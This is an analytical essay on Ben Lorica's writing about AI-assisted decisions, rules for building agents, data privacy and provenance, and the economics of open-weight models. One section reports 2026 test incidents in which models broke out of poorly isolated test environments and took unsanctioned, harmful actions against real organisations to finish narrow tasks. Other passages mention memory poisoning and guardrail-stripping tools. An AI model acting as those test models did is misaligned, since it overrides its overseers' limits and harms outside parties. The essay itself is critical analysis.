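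Gradient Flow reports that people with AI were right about a third as often and that their confidence nearly doubled, but it leaves out that the advice was wrong by design, so a reader could conclude that AI assistants usually make people less accurate. The experiments show how people respond to bad advice. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right, in which case answering more often might be sensible. Lorica's two figures, which the preprint's abstract also pairs, come from different conditions. Confidence nearly doubled when money was at stake, but people were right about a third as often in the groups with no stakes, where confidence rose about two and a half times.

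Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But participants stood to win or lose ten cents, so they could expect to gain by answering whenever they were more than 50% sure, and people with AI were on average well above that. Their threshold may not have changed, and they may have answered because they believed the AI.

If so, Lorica's proposal to base confidence figures on a system's past accuracy addresses the right problem, because a record of near-constant failure on film trivia would have warned people off. He also proposes having users commit to a view before seeing the recommendation, showing them where sources disagree, letting the system abstain, and escalating costly decisions. The experiments tested none of these remedies, but they give some indirect support to committing first. People with AI answered more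 questions yet got fewer right, so the advice must have displaced some correct answers. Making people ask for advice seems to offer little protection, because the results were much the same when the advice appeared automatically.

Money helped somewhat. In the third experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without. A company might get better approvals from staff who are accountable for the result, although ten cents on a film question is very different from a manager's responsibility for a payment.

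### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under cybersecurity testing had gone beyond their tests and affected real organisations or people. Lorica wrote of OpenAI's case that calling the models rogue "explains little", because the testers had switched off safety filters and the network isolation was weaker than they assumed. He saw these as decisions about architecture and configuration.

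Anthropic explains its own incidents in partly the same way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment, meaning that the models did not reliably act as intended. The models had engaged in motivated reasoning and been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. This admission deserves some weight because a developer would probably prefer to blame only the test environment.

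Configuration explains how the models could reach real systems, and misalignment explains why they went ahead once they could. Proper isolation would have prevented the harm even with the same models. Despite the faulty connection, the harm might also have been avoided if the models did not cause harm to complete a narrow task.

AISI's case is harder to explain by configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Access made those actions possible, but it does not explain why the model stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, but it also treats misalignment as an additional contributing cause.

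The explanations don't conflict, but Lorica is too quick to dismiss the model's behaviour. His thesis works best as advice to a company that buys a model, since the company usually can't retrain it but can restrict what it can access. The thesis is incomplete as an account of where the risk comes from, because a model's capability also affects how well the restrictions work. OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly isolated environment, and a weaker model might have stayed inside. Some agents also need the internet to do their jobs, so the company has to rely partly on how they behave online.

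The incidents more clearly support Lorica's advice on detection and records. He notes that apparently nobody spotted OpenAI's problem for days. Anthropic found one of its four incidents, which dated from January, only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. The company could investigate because it had kept the transcripts, but they helped little until someone searched them properly. It is less clear how often such incidents would happen in ordinary products, because the testers had removed safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

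### Nine rules for building agents

Later in August, Lorica turned from the risks to what companies should build. Gradient Flow's *Nine Practical Rules for Agents Doing Real Work* collects advice from teams that, he says, independently arrived at almost the same designs, so the rules are partly his and partly theirs. The teams' agreement is some evidence that the designs work, but it is weaker evidence if they read the same guides and attend the same conferences.

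**Hard limits belong in software.** A model may fail to follow its prompt. A company can prompt an agent never to refund more than $100, or it can have the payment system reject anything larger. Lorica prefers limits in software wherever failure would have material consequences, and would also leave calculations to ordinary code. Software limits also help against prompt injection, because an attacker who manipulates the model still has to get past the payment system. But they work only for rules that a programmer can state exactly, which excludes many important ones, such as not misleading customers.

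**An agent should have no more autonomy than its job needs.** Lorica would let conventional software run most of the workflow and use the model for the steps that require judgement. As a team learns which paths repeat reliably, it can turn them into code, so a mature agent has fewer choices to make than a new one. Where a field already has a trusted procedure, such as a diagnostic protocol in medicine, he would build the agent around it. He also favours small teams of agents with one coordinator, a few specialists and a critic that can block a result.

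Official procedures can be misleading, though. In an earlier Gradient Flow piece, *Stop upgrading your LLM. Start fixing your data*, Lorica described how introducing an agent might expose a workaround that a plant manager had used for years because the official process was too slow. A team that builds the written procedure into software could automate a process nobody follows.

**The design should allow for recovery from mistakes.** If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing ten without an error is

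0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60%.

Lorica uses this to explain why a three-step demonstration can look excellent while a longer process falls apart. His remedy is to add checkpoints, retries, reversible actions and checks that each action had the intended effect. If these catch and correct half the errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of finishing cleanly becomes

0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78, or about 78%.

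Independence means that the result of one step doesn't help predict the others, which is rarely true. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time in routine cases, which make up 90% of the total, but only 59% of the time in awkward ones. The average is still 95% per step, but about 81% of all cases now finish without an error, and almost all the awkward ones fail. The company would see a better overall figure than Lorica's, but the agent would almost never serve a small group of customers correctly.

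Recovery has the same problem, because a checker built on the same model may miss the cases that confuse the agent. A checker that catches half of all errors could catch hardly any of the difficult ones. The calculation also treats all errors alike, but an agent that opens the wrong customer's file at step two may then carry out the remaining eight steps correctly on the wrong account.

Agents can fail without producing an error message. Lorica reports in Gradient Flow that an unnamed financial firm tested an agent successfully for months, then learned from a quarterly audit that customer records in production had stopped updating. Bad data had built up for three months. Checking that each update had reached the database would have caught the problem on the first day.

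**The model and its harness need testing together.** The harness around a model includes its tools, memory, permissions and recovery steps. Lorica says that in one comparison, the best and worst harnesses for the same open model differed by 18 points in performance. He therefore wants companies to repeat their evals whenever they change the model or the harness. He doesn't identify the comparison's source, the model, the task or the number of harnesses. The number matters because the gap between best and worst tends to grow as more harnesses are tested, and one badly built harness can account for most of it. The advice is sound without the figure, since customers use the whole system.

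**A few distinct tools and well-organised knowledge work better than a large collection.** Lorica says that in one test an agent was slower and slightly less accurate when it had extra tools. He blames overlap, which leaves the model choosing between near-duplicates. In another example, a team replaced a pile of support documents with a diagnostic playbook and a router that matched each complaint to the right handbook. With the same model, the number of tokens (units of text) processed fell by 43% and errors by 48%.

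He again gives no source for these results. Without the starting error rate, a reader can't tell whether the playbook fixed a serious problem or a small one. The team also changed two things at once, so the improvement may have come from the router, the rewritten documents or both.

Lorica would also keep three kinds of information apart: what the agent needs for the current job, what it should remember from earlier jobs, and the company documents it may consult. Each needs its own rules for access and retention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if an attacker gets false information into an agent's memory, the agent may keep acting on that information long after the original source has gone.

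In Gradient Flow's *Why smarter agent architecture does not always improve results*, Lorica had described better evidence for simplicity, from a study of files that tell coding agents how to work in a particular codebase. AI-generated files lowered the agents' success rate and raised running costs by more than 20%, while developer-written files brought only modest gains. The agents followed the instructions and explored more of the code, but this did not improve their results. The finding also complicates his advice on knowledge, because giving an agent more guidance can make it perform worse. Lorica recommended testing every added component and keeping only those that improve results, and the nine rules should be tested the same way.

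### Agents in banks, utilities and factories

In November, Lorica (2026) concluded in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* that the rules mostly hold outside technology companies. At the electricity company Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the grid, but engineers check the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, between 70 and 80 specialised agents work in a chain to help prepare credit memos, and staff are responsible for the final analysis.

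Lorica cites both as support for hard limits and restricted autonomy. The DBS example fits less well with his preference for small teams of agents. By his own arithmetic, if 75 agents worked in sequence and each was right 99% of the time, only about 47% of memos would be free of errors. At 99.9%, about 93% would be. The bank's staff therefore need to check the analysis carefully, and the experiments on AI advice give some reason to doubt that people always will.

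Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft persuaded Lorica to qualify one of the rules. An agent that follows too rigid a script can't handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people, but doesn't prescribe every step an agent takes. Lorica now distinguishes between limiting an agent's authority and limiting how it reasons. For example, a company can let an agent investigate a complaint in any order and still prevent it from issuing a large refund. The distinction improves on the August version, which encouraged teams to remove open choices as an agent matured.

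The factory and retail examples mostly concern the work companies did before introducing agents. Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, connected an agent to live equipment data and reported that this cut a diagnosis from 20 minutes to about 20 seconds in an internal benchmark. The Dutch retailer HEMA built its assistant on a systems catalogue it had maintained for years. Lorica thinks these cases support fixing a company's knowledge before paying for a bigger model, though he adds that AI can now do some of the fixing.

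Lorica also noticed that some firms now provide access controls, monitoring and evals for their agents centrally, a point he had not emphasised in August. Giving each agent its own makes less sense as companies build more of them. At Lyft, customer support specialists write prompts for simple agents, while engineers supply the tools and safeguards and review the prompts before release.

Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. His Duke Energy example links to an Amazon press release, and his DBS example to a Google Cloud blog. Companies seldom publicise agents that failed, so these cases can't show whether failed agents followed the same rules. At the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, another of his examples, only 12% of AI proofs of concept had gone into wide use. Comparing those projects with the other 88% would better test whether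 the rules made a difference.

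## Control over data and models

### Four ways to protect private data

Lorica's writing on data began with privacy. He described four techniques for building models without exposing the underlying records in his 2018 keynote, and he noted in Gradient Flow that working systems were starting to combine these techniques.

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays where it is. Each phone or hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only its model changes to a central server, which averages them. These changes can still reveal information about the records. Google already used the technique in production, but Lorica said other companies lacked accessible tools for it.

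Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a finished model. The developer adds random noise at some stage of the training. Formally, a training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

If ε is 0.1, one person's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which usually reduces accuracy. Tools for ordinary data scientists were just emerging, and Lorica hoped building such models would become routine.

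Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. A hospital could use a cloud company's model without showing the company any patient records. Open-source libraries existed by 2018, but Lorica named speed as the main bottleneck.

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations compute a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a disease. Each hospital splits its count into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. A hospital with 12 cases might use 50, −61 and 23. Each hospital then adds the three parts it holds and publishes the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. Lorica called these methods promising but didn't say what they lacked. One weakness is that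 any two hospitals can together subtract their counts from the total and learn the third's, so a careful design might also add noise to the result.

### Where the data came from

By August 2026, Lorica's main worry about data was that a company might have had no right to use it, however well the company protected it. He counted this among the risks that lie outside the model. His example was a $1.5 billion settlement, approved by a federal judge, over pirated books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. He wrote in Gradient Flow that the important distinction is between training on lawfully obtained material and training on material from pirate libraries. The training process had worked as intended, and the liability came from a decision about where to get the books.

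A settlement binds the parties and sets no precedent, so it can't establish that lawfully bought material is safe to train on. It does show how much a bad source can cost. Lorica thinks the same question faces any company that fine-tunes a model, assembles a test set or lets a system search other people's content. He says such a company should be able to produce:

- an inventory of its datasets;
- the licence terms for each;
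- a clear answer on who pays if somebody sues;
- a current view of lawsuits involving its vendors;
- a way to replace a model or dataset without taking the product down.

Lorica believes very few teams could pull all this together at short notice, though he has no figures. The list extends the catalogue of models he proposed in 2019 to cover data. The last item is probably the hardest. A company can delete a disputed book from a search index, but if the book was used to train a model, the company may have to retrain from an earlier version, which requires knowing which data went into which version.

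A company that buys a model can't produce these records for the training data and has to rely on its contract. Open-weight models don't solve this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. This complicates Lorica's other big argument of 2026, that companies should make much more use of open-weight models.

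### The bet on open models

In July 2026 Lorica bet that open models would "end up absorbing most of the money and compute the world spends on AI". Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* rests the bet on four premises:

1. The best closed models hold a clear lead for only two to six months. Then a rival matches them or distils them, meaning that it trains its own model on their outputs.
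2. Cheaper models can do most routine work. An expensive model can plan a job and check the result while a cheap one carries out the steps.
3. Companies want to keep their data, prompts and agent traces (records of what their agents did), because these can train future models.
4. A supplier can change its prices or its model, and a government can cut off access entirely.

Lorica bases the second premise largely on his own experience, in which open models match the leading closed ones on most routine work at much lower cost. For the third, he later described companies that use their data to build their own models. His favourite example in Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* is Datadog, a software monitoring company whose forecasting model performed better when trained only on the company's own data than when public datasets were added. But Datadog built that model from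 scratch, so the example is better evidence that private data is valuable than that money will go to open models. The article also promotes a conference where companies present this kind of work.

His example for the fourth premise is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the facts support it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary put Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 under export controls, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

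Lorica doesn't mention that the government soon lifted the export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that access would begin returning on 1 July. This hardly weakens Lorica's point, since customers cut off in June had no warning and no date for the model's return. But Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could have switched to one of those. The episode is therefore a good argument for having a fallback, but a weaker one for choosing an open model as the fallback. An open model running on a company's own machines would matter more if a government cut off one or more suppliers entirely.

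### Being able to switch

Lorica advises companies to use closed models where they are clearly better and open ones where they are good enough, cheaper or more private. He wants companies to build the means of switching between models before they need it, including a router that sends each request to a suitable model, a common interface, evals and logs. The fallback should already be running in production, because an untested one gives a company no real bargaining power.

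He suggests that companies think in terms of "controlled versus resilient" instead of closed versus open. He doesn't define "controlled", but he seems to mean a system that can run only on the terms of a vendor, which may itself be under government pressure. A resilient system keeps running if any one lab or government withdraws its support. On this view, a closed model is dangerous only once a company can't replace it, and a company that depends on a single open model isn't resilient either.

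Switching models takes more work than changing the code. Vercel, whose gateway routes software teams' requests to many models, points out in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that its customers can change models with one line of code. They still have to test the new model with their existing harness. Being able to replace the model is also little help to a company that has moved its work into a lab's own applications. *Up the Stack*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI labs are most likely to find lasting profits in these applications, partly by deliberately making them hard to leave. Lorica has noticed the labs moving into applications, but he reads it mainly as a sign that they expect their prices to fall.

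Suppliers can also run into financial trouble. In Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose*, Lorica worries that borrowing pays for about a third of the data-centre boom and that twenty-year buildings depend on prices that may hold for only a year or two. He thinks AI is a good bet even if many of the data centres are not, and again advises customers to make sure they can switch suppliers.

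### What an open model costs

In June, Lorica argued in Gradient Flow's *Your AI bill is a tax on scale* that closed models' per-token prices suit a prototype but become expensive once a company runs a stable task millions of times a day. He also acknowledged that a company running its own model has to plan hardware, monitor the system and build safety controls that a closed provider would have included, and that in some organisations these costs can exceed all others.

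Gradient Flow's *Three New Models, One Signal About Where AI Spending Goes Next* estimates that the hardware needed to run GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, costs $80,000 to $150,000. Most teams therefore rent open models from a host, as Lorica acknowledges in Gradient Flow's *Multiple Dials, Not One*. That weakens his third premise, because a company that rents an open model sends its prompts to an outside firm, just as it would with a closed one. The company mostly gains bargaining power, since several hosts can offer the same weights.

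He also warns against comparing prices per token. A better measure is:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose an open model costs half as much per token as a closed model but uses 1.5 times as many tokens, and succeeds on 75% of tasks compared with the closed model's 90%. Its cost per finished task is then 0.5 × 1.5 × (0.90 ÷ 0.75) = 0.9 times the closed model's. That is a saving of only 10%, not counting the time spent finding failures. Even when tasks get cheaper, Lorica expects companies to run so many more of them that the total bill may rise.

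### Chinese models and export controls

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Lorica's opinion of them is mixed. He wrote in July that GLM 5.2 had matched or beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at finding security bugs. He soon cautioned that one test, in which GLM outdid Claude Code at about 17 cents a bug, had used software built specially for GLM. He considers American models well ahead as coding agents because their many serious users generate records of failures that help train better models. In his view, Chinese labs are short of chips, rely too heavily on distillation, tune their models to benchmarks and face pressure to ship consumer products.

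Lorica also says many European and American buyers won't use Chinese models. But many of Vercel's customers, wherever they are based, do use them. In July, models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek processed a quarter of all tokens on Vercel's gateway and nearly a third of those used for coding.

Lorica calls American policy towards China self-defeating. Washington blocked foreigners from using an American model while clearing advanced chips for export. He argues that earlier chip bans pushed Chinese labs towards homegrown hardware without stalling their progress, and he thinks the American approach hurts American companies and their customers. He would prefer cooperation, and wants the United States to respond to Chinese open models by building better ones. He was milder in an earlier Gradient Flow essay, *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*, where he accepted "surgical restrictions"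 on militarily sensitive hardware but thought efficient software and the movement of talent mattered more.

Supporters of the controls point to the difference in computing power. David Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that compares 2026 production of about 6.89 million chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of at least 43 to one. He adds that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have themselves described the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. He concludes that computing power is China's main chokepoint and that the advantage will last only if governments protect it, which he thinks Washington has been failing to do.

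Others dispute the claim that the export controls backfired. An opinion piece in the Asia Society's collection, *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, argues that critics overstate how fast and how well China is replacing foreign chips. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) describes the policy as a "strategic speed bump" that was never meant to be a wall.

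If so, Lorica's point that Chinese progress hasn't stalled doesn't show whether Chinese labs would have gone faster with more chips, and his own list of their troubles starts with chip shortages. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the controls but accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power. It also notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model.

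Lorica's argument about costs is stronger against the Fable order than against chip controls. Blocking a model drives away paying customers, who can turn to Chinese models, while withholding chips denies Chinese labs something they can't easily replace. Feith could agree with Lorica that blocking the model while selling the chips makes little sense, and conclude that Washington should stop selling the chips.

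### Whether the money will follow

Lorica sets no date or measure for his bet, so it is hard to say what would count as losing it. Vercel's figures show why the choice of measure matters. The August row comes from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), which reports a later release of the same data.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
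|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By August, open models accounted for most of the usage on this gateway but about a seventh of the spending. Those shares imply that an open-weight token cost roughly an eighth as much as a closed one. At that ratio, open models would need about 89% of all tokens to reach half the spending. Their low price attracts usage but also limits their share of spending, so the bet on spending could fail even if the bet on computing succeeds.

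Vercel's gateway covers only a small part of the market. Vercel values requests at list price, and its data exclude what companies spend on running models themselves, which would support Lorica's argument. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is also the most useful critic of the bet. In *What comes next with open models*, published there in March, he estimated that open models were 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones and expected the gap to grow. He argued that distillation was getting harder because the complex environments in which labs train their agents now matter most, and labs can hide those more easily than a model's answers. He added that progress was moving into fields such as law and medicine, where the data isn't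 on the public web.

Benchmark results so far support Lorica's view. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model but only about five to six to match the first strong closed agents. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, reported that the best open model was two points behind Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price, and estimated the usual lag at about four months. Lambert himself, in an Interconnects podcast from around the start of December, estimated that Chinese models were four to six months behind and American open models eight to nine.

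But benchmarks may overstate how good open models are, as Lambert suspected. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored higher than Fable 5 in the tests by Cloutier and colleagues, who still prefer Fable for their daily work.

A company with a short lead can also keep its prices high. OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a new model every 51 days on average, so by the time an open model catches up with one, customers who want the best have usually moved on to the next. In July, Vercel's customers paid 4.4 times as much for the average Anthropic token as for the average token from other companies, up from 3.4 times in June, and Anthropic took 65% of the spending on 30% of the tokens. Lambert's explanation in Interconnects is that people who rely on coding agents will keep paying for the best one because it makes them more productive.

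Lambert and Lorica are closer on the overall size of the market. Lambert expects the open-model economy to end up worth far more than OpenAI and Anthropic together, with the revenue spread thinly over many companies. Lorica's follow-up in the summer was narrower than his bet. He predicted that open models would take the "volume layer" of routine work, and that money would move into routing, testing, serving and applications. It is unclear whether all of that would count as spending on open models.

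The bet also depends on somebody continuing to make the models. Lambert argues that very few businesses have a financial reason to spend billions on something they give away. His main exception is Nvidia, because a thriving open ecosystem keeps it from depending on a few giant customers, but in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) he called the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback. Lorica was also worried in June, writing that companies could reverse the decision to release weights. By July he was more optimistic, citing new labs, consortiums and government-backed projects. Meta has since released a large open model, which supports Lorica's optimism, but *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) says Meta makes no money directly from the model, which supports Lambert's doubts about the financial reason for releasing one.

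### Attackers can run them too

Lorica concedes that attackers can run open models as freely as anyone else, and that tools such as Heretic quickly remove the models' safety guardrails. He mentions this drawback only briefly, but it deserves more attention, particularly since he praises an open model for finding security bugs.

A closed provider can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, and admits that the policy hurts it with customers. Nobody can do either once an attacker has downloaded an open model's weights. The privacy that Lorica values in open models therefore also makes their misuse hard to detect.

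A company that adopts an existing open model adds little to this danger, because the weights are already public. It is harder to decide whether labs should release ever stronger ones. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, some people argued that the world's software would not be ready for an open equivalent. Lambert (2026), in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, replied that they were turning many unknowns into one broad policy, which could itself weaken preparations for cyberattacks. Much depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If they trail by four to six months, defenders with access to the best closed model have about that long to find and fix the bugs it can expose. A shorter lag would favor Lorica's bet but give defenders less time.
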